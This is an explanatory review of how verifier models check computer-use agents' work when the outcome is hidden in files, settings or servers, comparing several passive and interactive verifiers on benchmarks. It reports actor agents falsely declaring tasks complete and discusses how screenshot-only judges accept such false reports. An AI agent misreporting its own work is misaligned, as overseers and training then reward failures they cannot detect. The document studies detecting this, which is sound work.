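# Checking a computer-use agent's work when the result is not on the final screen

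## When is a task's outcome missing from the final screen?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates ordinary software through its graphical interface. At each step, a vision-language model (a model that takes in images as well as text) receives a screenshot and issues the next action, such as a click, a keystroke or a scroll. The software responds, and the cycle repeats until the model marks the task as finished or runs out of steps. These agents work on desktops, phones and websites, doing tasks such as changing a browser setting, filling in a spreadsheet or ordering something from a shop.

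Increasingly, a second AI system then decides whether the agent did the task. Research papers call this system a judge, an evaluator or a reward agent, among other names. The plainest name is *verifier*, and the agent it checks is the *actor*.

The actor leaves behind a *trajectory* and a *terminal state*. The trajectory is the recorded sequence of screenshots and actions, often with the model's written reasoning. The terminal state is the full condition of the software when the actor stops, including any files, stored settings and server records that no window shows. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses one symbol for both the software's state and its screenshot, which is harmless unless the screenshot omits something relevant to the task. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses separate symbols, o_T for the actor's last observation and s_T for the terminal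 state. Success usually depends on s_T, but a verifier that reads only the trajectory has to judge it from o_T and the earlier observations.

A verifier that sees only the recorded trajectory, or part of it, is a *passive judge*. Other verifiers can also act in the software after the actor has stopped. For both kinds, the serious error is the *false positive*, in which the verifier accepts a failed attempt as a success. Sun and colleagues describe three ways this can happen: the actor leaves its edits unsaved, an operation fails without a visible warning, or the actor reports completion after doing only part of what the user asked.

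### One picture, two terminal states

Suppose a user asks the actor to correct a date in a report and save the file. If the actor corrects the date but the save fails, the final screen can look the same as it would after a successful save. The window shows the right date, but the file on disk still has the old one.

Let g(s) denote the screenshot that a terminal state s produces. The two runs end in different states s and s′ with g(s) = g(s′), and only s counts as success. A judge that sees only the final screenshot has no basis for treating them differently. If a share p of the runs that end on this screenshot saved the file, the judge's accuracy on those runs cannot exceed the larger of p and 1 − p. Only further evidence can raise this limit, even for a more capable model. In *VeriCUA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) make the same observation about identical screenshots and add that screenshots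 cannot confirm unsaved edits. Their system is separate from Sun and colleagues' system of the same name.

Many editors mark a modified document with a dot or an asterisk, so the final screen can sometimes show whether a file has unsaved changes. The step checker in *EchoPath* (2026), a memory system for interface agents, has instructions to look for these marks. But a mark helps only while the editor is in view, and it doesn't show whether the file was saved in the right folder or format.

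Earlier steps in the trajectory also help. A passive judge may find the keystroke that should have saved the file, or a frame in which the save dialog closes, but these show only an attempt, which may have failed. Many interfaces also separate choosing a value from committing it. *ComponentBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents on individual interface components, counts only the committed end state, so on some of its tasks an agent that picks the right option but never presses Apply, Save, OK or Confirm fails. The verifier prompt in *CANDID* (2026), a method for agents that run locally, lists the kinds of action whose completion needs direct evidence: saving, exporting, sending, creating, deleting and changing settings. This is a fair summary of the tasks whose outcome can be missing from the final screen, and they make up a good part of what people do with computers.

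Screenshots can also make a successful run look like a failure. *Interactive Reward Agent* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a LibreOffice Calc task in which an actor correctly updated the spreadsheet file from the command line, but the open window did not refresh. A model judging the run from screenshots, which still showed the old contents, marked it as a failure.

Even a result that is nominally on the final screen may not be legible in a screenshot. *OpenComputer* (2026), a collection of software environments with built-in checks, gives two examples. In a dense spreadsheet with thin grid lines, a scaled-down screenshot can look right even when a value is in the wrong cell. In a long terminal session, the decisive facts are in log lines, exit codes and files, but a screenshot captures only one scroll position and one arrangement of panes.

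### Where the evidence lies

*Hidden state* is the part of the terminal state that decides success but does not appear on the final screen. It can be in several places, and its location determines what a verifier needs to reach it.

The outcome may be on another screen of the same application. After an actor sends an email, the compose window closes and the inbox returns, much as it would if the actor had discarded the draft. The sent message is in the sent folder, a click or two away. Settings several menus deep can be hidden in the same way. Cui and colleagues describe a user who wants to switch on Do Not Disturb on Ubuntu, a Linux desktop system. The third screenshot shows the notification panel open with the switch off. The actor clicks the switch, the panel disappears (a timeout or a misplaced click may have closed it), and the fourth screenshot shows only the desktop. The actor then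 reports success, but the record doesn't show whether the switch is on. The verifier opened the panel again and found it still off.

The outcome may also be in a file or a configuration entry on the machine. Shi and colleagues give the example of exporting a presentation to the desktop as an image called res.png, which leaves the presentation window looking the same. They also describe a user who wants the video player VLC to hide its controls and keep them hidden after a restart. The final screenshot shows a player without controls whether or not the change will survive a restart, and the difference is a line in VLC's configuration file. Spreadsheets have a smaller version of this problem, since a cell that displays 42 can look the same whether it holds a formula or a typed number. *StateAct* (2026), an agent design with its own checking stage, lists the formulas in a saved spreadsheet among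 the things to verify.

Photos on a phone are files too, though people seldom think of them that way. *ProRe* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a task to take two photos. The screenshots from the task do not show whether it succeeded, and Dai and colleagues remark that even a human evaluator could not tell from them. The evidence is in the gallery, which should hold two new pictures. Where the evidence is stored is a separate matter from how a verifier reaches it. A verifier with command-line access could list the files in the photo folder, while one without it has to open the gallery as a person would.

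Third, the evidence may be on a remote server. When an actor pays a bill through a bank's website, the bank's systems record the payment, and the page in the browser shows at best a copy of that record from when the page loaded. A verifier could in principle inspect a file on the user's own machine, but it cannot inspect the bank's database. Dai and colleagues note more generally that access to application databases is often unavailable. The verifier must usually rely on what the service shows in its interface, such as a list of recent transactions.

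The last case is a screen that appeared only briefly. Applications often confirm an action with a small banner, such as "Message sent", that fades after a few seconds. The recording is a series of still pictures, and Dai and colleagues point out that observations at fixed intervals can miss such transitions. If the banner came and went between two screenshots, neither the trajectory nor the final screen contains it. Unlike in the other cases, going back may not help, because the verifier cannot recover the banner. It can only look for a more lasting trace of the action in one of the other places. A sent message leaves such a trace, but a sound that the user asked the actor to play once may not.

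Sometimes the final screen shows the outcome but not the information needed to judge it. In another of Shi and colleagues' cases, the user has drafted a reminder about unpaid tuition and asks the actor to add the right recipients. The final screen shows the draft with four addresses, but not the payment spreadsheet needed to check whether they are the right ones. The task is therefore as hard to verify as it would be if the addresses themselves were hidden.

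### How often it happens in one benchmark

Shi and colleagues built GUI-RewardBench, a test set published in July 2026, to measure how accurately verifiers judge desktop tasks. It contains 321 trajectories across ten categories of Ubuntu applications. They sorted the trajectories by the kind of evidence each trajectory requires.

| What a verifier has to inspect | Trajectories | Share |
|---|---|---|
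| A file the actor produced or changed (document, spreadsheet, image, PDF) | 192 | 60% |
| Preferences, configuration files, default programs or system settings | 89 | 28% |
| The visible interface | 40 | 12% |

By this count, seven in eight trajectories need evidence beyond the final screen. That rate shouldn't be applied to ordinary use, because Shi and colleagues deliberately focused on these cases. They took tasks from OSWorld, an established set of desktop tasks for agents, and wrote others by hand, with an emphasis on evidence scattered across files, preferences and settings. A person's working day would involve more reading and looking things up, where the answer is on the screen or in the agent's reply.

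The method of construction shaped the sample in a second way. After two agents produced the trajectories, the researchers replayed each one three times on fresh virtual machines and kept it only if it ended in much the same state every time, which removed six of 327 candidates. Replay works well for editing a local document but badly for a purchase or a bank transfer, because the effects of the first attempt remain when the second begins. So the three categories have no separate place for evidence on a remote server, where the outcomes users care about most will often be. GUI-RewardBench therefore probably overstates how common hidden outcomes are, while leaving out the kind that is hardest to inspect.

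### "Easy to verify, hard to solve"

If the evidence is not on the final screen, a verifier can go and fetch it. This makes sense if the task is, in Cui and colleagues' phrase, "easy to verify, hard to solve", which they say is true of many tasks. In their example, a user asks an agent to buy a book on reinforcement learning. The actor has to open a shopping application, search for the title, place the order and pay, while the verifier only has to check the order page for the book.

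The idea that work can be easier to check than to do is much older than computer-use agents. Complexity theory has a large class of problems, such as sudoku, for which a proposed solution is quick to check but nobody knows a quick way to find one. In AI alignment, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gave an early general statement of the idea. It proposed learning what a user wants from their feedback and then training an agent against that learned standard, so that nobody has to write the standard down. Leike (2019) made the premise explicit in a set of slides, which list the assumption that for many tasks "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior" but add that some tasks are hard to evaluate.

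Oversight relies on the premise that evaluation is easier than behavior, since the plan is to reuse that premise at every level. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* proposes that agents trained at one stage help the user evaluate the agents of the next, with the aim of reaching domains too complex for people to judge unaided. According to a summary of the agenda quoted by a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *New safety research agenda*, one can progress from simple tasks to more complex ones if evaluation is easier than behavior. If it is not, an overseer needs roughly the abilities of the system it oversees, and the process cannot start.

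Reinforcement learning has an actor attempt tasks many times and strengthens the behavior behind the attempts that earn a reward, so every attempt needs a verdict. In one experiment, Cui and colleagues trained an actor on about 6,000 tasks with 16 attempts at each, which required about 96,000 verdicts, too many for people to supply by hand. If checking each attempt took as much interaction with the software as the attempt itself, verification would roughly double the interaction that training requires. False positives also harm training, because they reward the actor for reaching a screen that only looks finished.

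Dai and colleagues give a reason to expect the premise to hold for software interfaces. Doing a task requires an unbroken run of correct actions, whereas checking it only requires reaching the right page, and wrong turns on the way do no harm. Their check for a deleted file, for example, is to search for it. This is plausible, but checking a software task differs from checking a sudoku in an important way. A completed sudoku grid contains all the evidence a checker needs, while an actor that changes a setting hands over only a picture of the desktop. The verifier therefore has to find the evidence before assessing it, and the classical argument covers only the assessment.

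The book is an easy case because shops keep a page listing the customer's purchases, and one look at it shows that the purchase exists. Shi and colleagues report a harder case. A user wants Chrome to stop opening an unwanted website at launch, and the screenshots from before and after the actor's work look the same. To confirm that the website was gone, the verifier had to rule out each place it could come from, so it ran eight commands to check the browser's profile, the folders for administrator policies and the desktop shortcuts. Without a command line, it would have had to open Chrome's settings and work through the same menus as the actor.

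## How does a verifier go and look for the missing evidence?

*Interactive verifiers*, which can act in the software, gather evidence through *probes*. A probe is an action, such as opening a menu or reading a file, that reveals something about the terminal state without doing any of the task. Four interactive verifiers, published between September 2025 and October 2026, organize the search differently: ProRe (Dai and colleagues), VAGEN (Cui and colleagues), the Interactive Reward Agent, or IRA (Shi and colleagues), and VeriCUA (Sun and colleagues). All four prompt existing models, whereas a different system also called VeriCUA (Wang and colleagues) trains a model for verification.

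The Do Not Disturb task is a good example for comparing all four verifiers. In that attempt, the panel closed before a screenshot could show whether the actor's click had worked. Only Cui and colleagues ran their verifier on it. The published prompts and rules of the other three imply what they would do, though a real run could still go wrong.

### Giving a second agent an errand

ProRe splits the work between two models. A *reasoner*, a general-purpose language model, decides what to look for and later gives the verdict, but never operates the software. An *evaluator agent*, of the same kind as the actor, operates the interface. Dai and colleagues divide the work this way because general-purpose models are good at working out what an instruction implies but have little information about how particular apps behave. In one of their cases, an actor turned on Bluetooth by pressing "Pair new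 device", which does so as a side effect. A general-purpose model judging the recording lacked this information and gave the wrong verdict.

From the user's instruction, the reasoner works out what evidence would confirm that the task is done and writes it down. It then turns this into a probing task of at most twenty words, phrased like an ordinary user request. For example, if the user asked for a new contact, the probing task is to find that contact's phone number. If success depends on several things, the reasoner can write a series of probing tasks.

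The reasoner writes probing tasks without seeing what the actor did, and Cui and colleagues object that such a task can have no basis in the software. One of Dai and colleagues' published examples seems to have this fault. The user wants the actor to read a list of transactions in Markor, a notes app, and log the reimbursable ones in a separate expense app. The probing task refers to transactions in "the pro expense file in Markor", which would send the evaluator agent to the notes app. Another probing task covers only half of the user's instruction, which is to move a note from one folder to another. The evaluator agent has to find the note in the second folder, where it would also be if the actor had copied it instead of moving it. For a similar task with an image file, the reasoner's probing task covered both folders.

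The evaluator agent carries out the probing task from the point where the actor stopped, and may take no more steps than the actor did. ProRe then condenses both runs into short claims, each with the numbers of the steps that support it. For edits and deletions, the claims about the actor's run should also describe the item before the change. For example, if the task is to remove duplicate expenses while keeping one of each, the final list can show that no duplicates remain, but the earlier screens are needed to check that the actor didn't delete every copy of an expense.

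For the claims about the evaluator agent's own run, the prompt compares the agent to a detective who arrives after the suspect has left. The claims should describe only what the actor left behind, not what the evaluator agent did. If the evaluator agent presses Save to see what happens, the saved file is not evidence that the actor saved it. Before judging, the reasoner checks again and discards any claim about an effect that the evaluator agent caused or may have caused. It then sorts the remaining claims by whether they confirm, contradict or add to the claims about the actor's run, and answers success or failure. There is no formula for getting from this comparison to the answer, so the reasoner decides how much a contradiction matters.

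For the Do Not Disturb attempt, the reasoner would ask whether the mode is on, and the evaluator agent would open the notification panel to check. One set of claims would include the actor's click on the switch, and the other would show that the switch is off. The reasoner should then judge the attempt a failure.

ProRe also has two optional extensions for cases where one probe finds too little. In the first, the reasoner reads what the last probe found and writes a better one, and a majority vote combines the rounds. In the second, the system replays the actor's recorded actions on several emulated phones and sends an evaluator agent into each to probe it. This parallel probing helped more than rewriting the probe. Dai and colleagues suggest this may be because the reasoner knows too little about interfaces to learn from a failed probe.

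### Reading the recording first

Cui and colleagues also object to ProRe because the recording often already contains the answer. ProRe uses the recording mainly for comparison with the probe's results, whereas VAGEN examines it first. VAGEN also uses a single model to plan, look and judge, so that no information is lost between a planner that can't see the software and an agent that can.

Before this verifier starts, another model condenses the actor's written reasoning and actions into one sentence per step. It drops plans and intentions, and keeps what the actor said was on the screen and what the actor did. In the example in the prompt, an actor explains why Ubuntu's own package system is the easiest way to install Spotify, then opens a terminal. The summary mentions the terminal and a desktop notification, but not the explanation.

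The verifier has four tools. One retrieves any earlier screenshot from the recording, and the others run shell commands, run Python code, and operate the interface with the same actions as the actor. On phones, where command-line access is not normally available, it has only the screenshot tool and the interface. The work then has three stages:

1. The verifier reads the instruction, the step summaries and the final screenshot, without using any tool. If these settle the matter, it gives its verdict and stops.
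2. Otherwise it retrieves the earlier screenshots that look most relevant, and reconsiders after each one.
3. If the recording still doesn't settle the matter, it probes the software, preferably with shell commands or Python before clicking through the interface.

The verifier judges each attempt a success or a failure and rates its confidence as low, medium or high. When there are several attempts at the same task, the system submits the one judged successful with the highest confidence. The confidence is not used to train the actor.

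On the Do Not Disturb attempt, the verifier retrieved the third and fourth screenshots, but neither showed the switch after the click. It took a new screenshot, which showed a software-update notification and so suggested that the mode was off. It then clicked in the wrong corner and opened the power menu, closed that with the Escape key, and clicked the clock, which opened the correct panel and showed that the switch was off. After running three shell commands to confirm this, the verifier answered failure with high confidence.

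In this run, the verifier didn't follow its prompt very closely. It was told to prefer shell commands to clicking, but it clicked first. It was also told to stop once it had enough evidence, but it carried on after seeing the switch. Neither departure did any harm here, but they show that the stages are instructions that a model may not follow. The same model decides at the end of the first stage whether it needs to look further, and a mistake there would go unnoticed.

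### Checking a list of conditions

Many instructions ask for more than one thing, and a verifier that gives a single overall verdict can overlook one of them. IRA splits the instruction into parts before looking for evidence. It receives the instruction, the first and last screenshots, and access to the machine as the actor left it. It proposes a list of completion conditions based on the instruction and screenshots, each a concrete requirement on the final state. For example, the user who wants VLC's controls hidden even after a restart has two requirements. The prompt forbids conditions beyond what the user asked for.

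IRA then checks the conditions in a loop. It writes down what information it needs, makes one tool call, reads the result, and repeats until it can decide. Its system tools run commands, read files, and fetch the accessibility tree, a structured text description of the elements on the screen. Its application tools extract the contents of documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Its interface tools click and type, and Shi and colleagues make these the last resort. If one source gives no clear answer, IRA should try another, and a condition that it can't verify counts as unsatisfied.

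The VLC run shows why clicking comes last. IRA looked for VLC's settings in a folder that didn't exist, found the right folder, and read a settings file that didn't list the option. It then tried to restart VLC to see whether the controls stayed hidden, but missed the close button three times. It went back to the command line and found the option in a second settings file. A missed click can take longer to correct than a wrong path because it may produce no response, whereas a wrong path produces an error message.

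But command-line access doesn't always make it easier to check whether the actor's output is correct. In another of Shi and colleagues' runs, the user wanted the price of one item on a photographed receipt recorded in a new document. IRA could confirm with a single command that the document contained the number 15, but to know whether 15 was right, it had to read the receipt, just as the actor had. The machine had no text-recognition software, and several attempts to open the image by clicking and typing failed. IRA finally launched an image viewer from the command line and zoomed in until it could read the price.

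For the verdict, each of the N conditions gets a score yᵢ of 1 if the evidence shows that it holds and 0 otherwise. The reward is the average of these scores:

r = (y₁ + y₂ + … + y_N) / N

The attempt counts as a success if r is greater than 0.8. With five conditions or fewer, one unsatisfied condition means failure, since four out of five is exactly 0.8. With six conditions, an attempt that misses one still passes, since five out of six is about 0.83. But the prompt defines every condition as strictly necessary, so one unsatisfied condition should always mean failure.

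The verdict can therefore depend on how finely IRA divides the task. Suppose the user wants six cells of a spreadsheet corrected and the actor gets one wrong. The reward is 0 if IRA writes one condition covering all six cells, but the attempt succeeds if it writes one condition per cell. Shi and colleagues list conditions that are too broad or too narrow among the causes of IRA's remaining errors. The effect may be smaller than the formula implies, because in the published runs the model itself reports the reward and could mark an attempt down for one serious fault.

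The Do Not Disturb task has only one condition, that the mode is on. The final screenshot shows just the desktop, so IRA would probably run a command to read the stored setting. The result would give a reward of 0 without anyone opening the notification panel.

### Observed evidence and claimed evidence

In the three systems described so far, a model decides what the evidence shows. Sun and colleagues use fixed rules for part of that decision and apply them to findings with known sources.

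VeriCUA inspects the software before it writes any requirements. A request to save a note, for example, doesn't include the location of the notes app's files. A verifier that guesses the folder may later mark a good attempt as failed because that folder is empty. On a phone, VeriCUA inspects up to three installed apps and six databases, including how the databases are organized.

The verifier then lists the requirements and marks each as hard or soft. Only hard requirements decide the verdict, and each must follow from the instruction. The verifier treats what it found during the inspection, such as the notes folder, as a place to look for evidence, not as an extra requirement. Quantities must match exactly. In one of Sun and colleagues' cases, the user asked for one video, but the actor recorded three clips and reported that it was done. A judge that saw the final screenshot accepted the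 attempt, and so did an automatically generated checking program. VeriCUA rejected it after reading the phone's media records. The system keeps a record of the app's storage from before the actor started so that it can tell new files from old ones.

For each hard requirement, the verifier writes two checks, which look in different places where possible. Each check consists of read-only queries to the device and a test to apply to the results. The surrounding program, called the harness, runs the queries and labels every result by its source. The model must cite the query behind each finding, and the harness rejects any finding that cites a query that never ran.

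The most important label separates *attested* from *asserted* evidence. Attested evidence is an observation of the task's state, such as a file's contents, a database entry or a screenshot taken after the relevant action. Asserted evidence is a record of what the actor intended or said, such as its completion message. A screenshot taken before an action also counts as asserted when the question is whether that action worked. Asserted evidence can help the verifier decide where to look, but it can't establish on its own that a requirement is met. When the user has asked a question, the verifier is checking the actor's answer, so the record of that answer counts as attested. The record establishes what the actor answered, but the verifier still has to find out whether the answer is right.

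The harness also labels evidence as persistent, such as a saved file, or volatile, such as the current screen. When the verifier has access to the machine, the verdict follows from these rules:

- A requirement is met if at least one persistent, attested observation confirms it.
- A requirement is unmet if two separate probes refute it.
- Any other requirement is unknown.
- The attempt succeeds if every hard requirement is met, and fails if any is unmet. Otherwise the verifier withholds its verdict.

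One observation can establish that a requirement is met, but refuting it takes two, because a query can find nothing just because it was run in the wrong place. Finding the right text in a saved file, however, is hard to explain unless the save worked. Requiring a second refutation doesn't let failed attempts through, because a requirement with only one refutation stays unknown, and the system never accepts an attempt with an unknown hard requirement.

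On the Do Not Disturb attempt, the actor's report of success would count as asserted. The third screenshot, with the panel open, was taken before the click, so it can't show whether the click worked. Reading the stored setting would give one refutation, and reading the panel or a second system record would give another. With both refutations, the verifier would fail the attempt. If only one of the two queries worked, it would give no verdict.

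The other three systems treat the actor's account differently. ProRe's prompt asks for claims about the actor's run to be written as if the actor were reporting its own work, and one of its example claims is that a phone number "was successfully updated". This mixes what the screen showed with what the actor believed, and ProRe relies on the probe to expose the difference. VAGEN removes the actor's plans, but its summaries still come from the actor's text rather than the screenshots. If the actor wrote that Do Not Disturb was now on, the sentence would look like a description of the screen, so it could stay in the summary and influence the first stage, where the verifier may stop without probing. IRA avoids this problem by receiving none of the actor's text. But it also receives none of the screenshots between the first and the last, so it can't see a confirmation banner that appeared in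 one of them.

The label "attested" describes only the type of source, so evidence from the wrong file still counts as attested. A model still has to judge whether an observation is relevant to the requirement. Sun and colleagues' rules prevent a verifier from accepting the actor's word as proof, but they can't ensure that the verifier looked in the right place.

If only a recording is available, Sun and colleagues' verifier applies the same steps to the screenshots and logs. It makes up to three passes, and in each it looks first for supporting evidence and then for refuting evidence. If it still can't decide, it falls back on a quick judgment that a model made beforehand from the recording.

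### Probing always, or only when the recording is inconclusive

All four systems would probably reject the actual Do Not Disturb attempt. They diverge more clearly if the facts change a little.

| System | If the final screenshot had shown the switch on | If no probe could find the setting |
|---|---|---|
| ProRe | Opens the panel anyway | The reasoner has to decide from the actor's unconfirmed claims |
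| VAGEN | Can accept the attempt without probing | Gives a verdict, possibly with low confidence |
| IRA | May accept the screenshot, if it treats the condition as visible | Counts the condition as unsatisfied, so the attempt fails |
| Sun and colleagues' VeriCUA | Still needs to read the stored setting | Withholds its verdict |

The middle column shows the main design choice, which is when to probe. ProRe sends its evaluator agent into the software after every attempt. Sun and colleagues' VeriCUA also has to probe whenever it has access to the machine, since it accepts nothing without a persistent observation. VAGEN probes only when its model finds the recording inconclusive. IRA decides separately for each condition, using the screenshots for what is plainly visible and its tools for everything else.

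Cui and colleagues argue for selective probing mainly because each probe takes time and model calls, and tasks differ so much in difficulty that a fixed routine wastes effort on the easy ones. A misdirected probe can also do harm by adding irrelevant evidence to a case that the recording had already settled. ProRe uses a separate filter to remove such evidence before the comparison, and Dai and colleagues found that ProRe's verdicts got slightly worse without the filter.

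In selective probing, the verifier decides whether to probe by looking at the same pictures whose reliability is in doubt. A verifier that stops at the first stage because the evidence looks clear will accept the report whose corrected date failed to save. Suppose the recording can't settle the outcome in a share h of all attempts, and the verifier wrongly thinks it can in a fraction m of those. The verifier then judges a share h × m of all attempts from a recording that doesn't contain the answer. A verifier that always probes avoids this error, but it also probes the remaining 1 − h of attempts, where the recording would have been enough.

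The savings from selective probing therefore depend on the tasks. In the benchmark that Shi and colleagues built, only one attempt in eight could be judged from the visible interface, so a careful verifier would skip few probes unless earlier screenshots often provided enough evidence. With tasks that mostly involve looking things up, it could skip most probes. The risk depends on m, which is harder to determine. Cui and colleagues report how many tasks involved each tool, but not how often the verdicts were wrong when the verifier stopped at the first stage. They did find that VAGEN's verdicts got worse without the three-stage order, but the version without stages was also free to decide when to probe, so the comparison doesn't show how large the risk is.

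A verifier could instead use the user's instruction to decide whether to probe. It would probe whenever the user asked the agent to save, send or delete something or change a setting, even if the final screenshot looked convincing, and would rely on the screenshot if the user only wanted a page opened. Some probes would still be unnecessary, but the verifier would no longer pass the failed save just because the window looked right.

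## How much does looking improve the verdicts and the agents trained on them?

To measure what probing adds, researchers give several verifiers the same attempts and compare their verdicts with a reference label for each attempt. The label usually comes from a *checking script*, task-specific code that reads the relevant files or settings and returns success or failure. A verifier can disagree with the label by accepting a failed attempt (a false positive) or rejecting a successful one. Accuracy counts both errors, so two verifiers with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how often they make each one. The *false positive rate* is the share of failed attempts that a verifier accepts, so it counts only the more serious error.

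### The same attempts, with and without access to the software

Cui and colleagues tested VAGEN against seven other verifiers on 361 tasks from OSWorld-Verified, a corrected edition of the OSWorld desktop tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the tasks and was also the model in every verifier, so differences between the verifiers can't be due to one having a stronger model. The table below compares four of the eight verifiers.

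| Verifier | Evidence it could use | Accuracy | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiRL's judge | Final screenshot | 73.8% | about 29 | about 64 |
| FullTrajEval | All actions, last 15 screenshots | 84.7% | about 30 | about 25 |
| ProRe | Recording, plus a probe every time | 87.3% | about 24 | about 22 |
| VAGEN | Recording, plus probes when needed | 92.9% | about 14 | about 11 |

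Cui and colleagues report the accuracies. The counts, out of roughly 125 failures and 236 successes, are calculated from their reported precision (the share of accepted attempts that really succeeded) and recall (the share of successes that the verifier accepted).

FullTrajEval missed far fewer successes than the judge that saw only the final screenshot, but it accepted just as many failures. One would expect this if many of those failures were not visible in the screenshots. Earlier screenshots show work that the last one leaves out, which helps a judge recognize a success, but they often can't show whether the work took effect. Two stricter passive judges, WebRL's and AndroidGen's, accepted only about 17 and 15 failures, close to VAGEN's total, but each rejected about 54 successes. Of the eight verifiers, only VAGEN made few errors of both kinds.

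VAGEN also differs from FullTrajEval in other ways. For example, it can retrieve any screenshot, whereas FullTrajEval was given only the last 15 because of limits on how much the model can read at once. Removing only VAGEN's tools for acting in the software is therefore a better test of probing. Without them, VAGEN's accuracy, measured against the benchmark's scripts, fell from 83.1% to 78.5%, about level with FullTrajEval's 78.1%. On attempts by a much weaker actor, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, it fell from 85.0% to 79.2%. Access to the software thus added about five points on these tasks. The recording still mattered, since removing only the tool for retrieving old screenshots lowered accuracy by 2.6 points with the stronger actor.

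VAGEN scores 92.9% in one comparison and 83.1% in the other because the labels differ. The scripts first labelled every attempt. Cui and colleagues then audited the attempts that the scripts had passed and found no mistakes. Two annotators reviewed the attempts that the scripts had failed and agreed that 34 of them had succeeded. With these corrections, VAGEN's lead over FullTrajEval grows from five points to eight. Cui and colleagues don't state whether the annotators could inspect the machine. If they saw only recordings, some of those 34 attempts may be hidden failures that now count as successes. But such mislabelling would penalize a verifier that inspected the machine and found the failure, so it can't easily explain VAGEN's lead.

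### Where the improvement shows up

On GUI-RewardBench, Shi and colleagues found a gain of similar size, but it came mostly from recognizing more successes. With GPT-5.5 as its model, IRA agreed with the script labels on 86.9% of the attempts. The four passive judges scored 78.8% (DistRL), 78.5% (DigiRL), 67.6% (ZeroGUI) and 47.0% (WebRL). WebRL's judge, which comes from work on web tasks, accepted only one attempt. When Shi and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 just the instruction and the first and last screenshots, it scored 78.5%, so IRA's tools and procedure added 8.4 points with the same model.

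The two passive judges, DigiRL and DistRL, accepted 5% and 6% of the failures, which left little room for improvement, and IRA accepted about 5%. But IRA rejected 22% of the successes, while the passive judges rejected more than a third. Percentages are fairer to compare than counts here because the script labels whatever state each verifier leaves behind, so the number of successes varies between verifiers. IRA's improvement was clearest for VLC, the email program Thunderbird, and tasks that span several applications, where the evidence is often in hidden state.

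These results are compatible with Cui and colleagues'. A judge that can't see the outcome has to guess, and its prompt and model influence whether it tends to accept hidden failures or reject successes it can't confirm. Probing can reduce either error. A passive judge can have a low false positive rate just by being strict, so that rate alone doesn't show that it can tell successes from failures.

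Access to the software helps only if the verifier can use it well. Shi and colleagues tested a version of IRA that could click and type but had neither its list of conditions nor its other tools. With GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, both precision and recall improved over screenshots alone. With Qwen3.6, an open model, precision improved but recall fell sharply. They suggest that a verifier that can't navigate reliably may take its own failure to find evidence as a sign that the actor failed. The full version of IRA avoided most of this problem. With Qwen3.6, it scored 85.0%, against 78.8% for the same model with only screenshots.

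Sun and colleagues report that their VeriCUA had a much lower false positive rate than a passive judge using the same model. On OSWorld, it accepted 13.9% of the failed attempts, compared with 27.9% for the passive judge. The rate fell from 15.4% to 7.7% on AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, and from 24.8% to 5.4% on ScienceBoard, which uses scientific software. The success and failure labels came from the benchmarks' own scripts. VeriCUA also rejected about 80% of the actors' false reports of success.

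Part of the fall occurs because VeriCUA can withhold a verdict. Sun and colleagues score a withheld verdict as a rejection, so it can never count as a false positive. On OSWorld, VeriCUA gave a verdict on only 78% of the attempts. The published rates imply that it accepted about 17% of the failures it decided, which is still well below 27.9%, although those attempts may have been easier. They also imply that about a quarter of the successes received no verdict. The missing verdicts matter little to someone collecting examples of good work, who can discard the undecided attempts, but they matter more to someone measuring how often an agent succeeds.

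### How far a passive judge can go

Most of the passive judges in these comparisons just put some screenshots and a prompt into one model call. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more thorough passive judge, the Universal Verifier, which judges web tasks from recordings.

The Universal Verifier first writes scoring criteria from the user's instruction alone, because earlier versions that wrote and scored the criteria in one step tended to fit them to what the actor had done. It then rates every screenshot for relevance to each criterion and examines the most relevant few, so that a decisive screenshot isn't lost among dozens of others. It scores the criteria once from the record of actions and again with the screenshots. A difference between the scores can expose a claim that the actor made up, such as a price that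 appeared on no page. A separate check looks for things the user didn't ask for, such as an extra item in the cart. Finally, the verifier decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. For one attempt with 47 screenshots, the process took 65 model calls.

Rosset and colleagues tested the Universal Verifier on two sets of attempts by a small web agent, Fara-7B. It accepted 1% of the failures among 140 attempts labelled by their own experts, and 8% among 106 attempts labelled by outside annotators. Two older passive judges accepted far more. WebVoyager's judge accepted 45% of the failures in the first set and 60% in the second, and WebJudge accepted 22% and 40%. Much of this gap was due to their older models. When Rosset and colleagues switched both judges to GPT-5.2, the model the Universal Verifier uses, WebVoyager's judge accepted 10% and 28%, and WebJudge accepted 7% and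 26%.

The Universal Verifier also rejected about a third of the successes in each set. On the first set, the upgraded versions of the older judges rejected more, 44% and 57%, so the Universal Verifier is not simply accepting fewer failures by rejecting more successes. After correcting for chance, it agreed with the outside annotators about as much as they agreed with each other.

OS-Themis, another passive verifier from 2026, divides a task into ordered milestones, checks each one in the recording, and then reviews its findings. Sun and colleagues compared it with a judge that makes a single model call. On the hard part of OSReward, a collection of recordings with human labels, OS-Themis scored 65.7% and the simpler judge 57.4%. But on the full collection the simpler judge was slightly ahead, 82.2% to 80.2%. Sun and colleagues' VeriCUA, working from the same recordings without access to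 the software, scored 70.4% on the hard part and 87.2% overall. Reading the recording carefully therefore helps even without access to the software, and some of interactive verifiers' advantage over simple judges may come from their more careful procedure.

### What the labellers could see

At face value, the Universal Verifier's 1% false positive rate is lower than that of any interactive verifier above, but the rate counts only the failures that the labels identify. In the tests on live software, the labels came from scripts that could read the machine. Rosset and colleagues' outside annotators first saw only the instruction, the unscored criteria and the recording, then saw the Universal Verifier's verdict and scores and could revise their judgments. For the in-house set, Rosset and colleagues describe the labelling guidelines but not what the experts saw.

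If the actor's change failed without leaving a trace in the recording, the verifier and the annotator could both take the attempt for a success, and the label would agree with the verifier's mistake. Suppose 100 attempts fail, and 20 of them look exactly like successes in the recording. Annotators who see only the recording label those 20 as successes. A verifier that accepts 1% of the 80 visible failures and 68% of whatever looks like a success will have a measured false positive rate of 1%. Its true rate is about 14%, because it also accepts about 14 of the 20 hidden failures.

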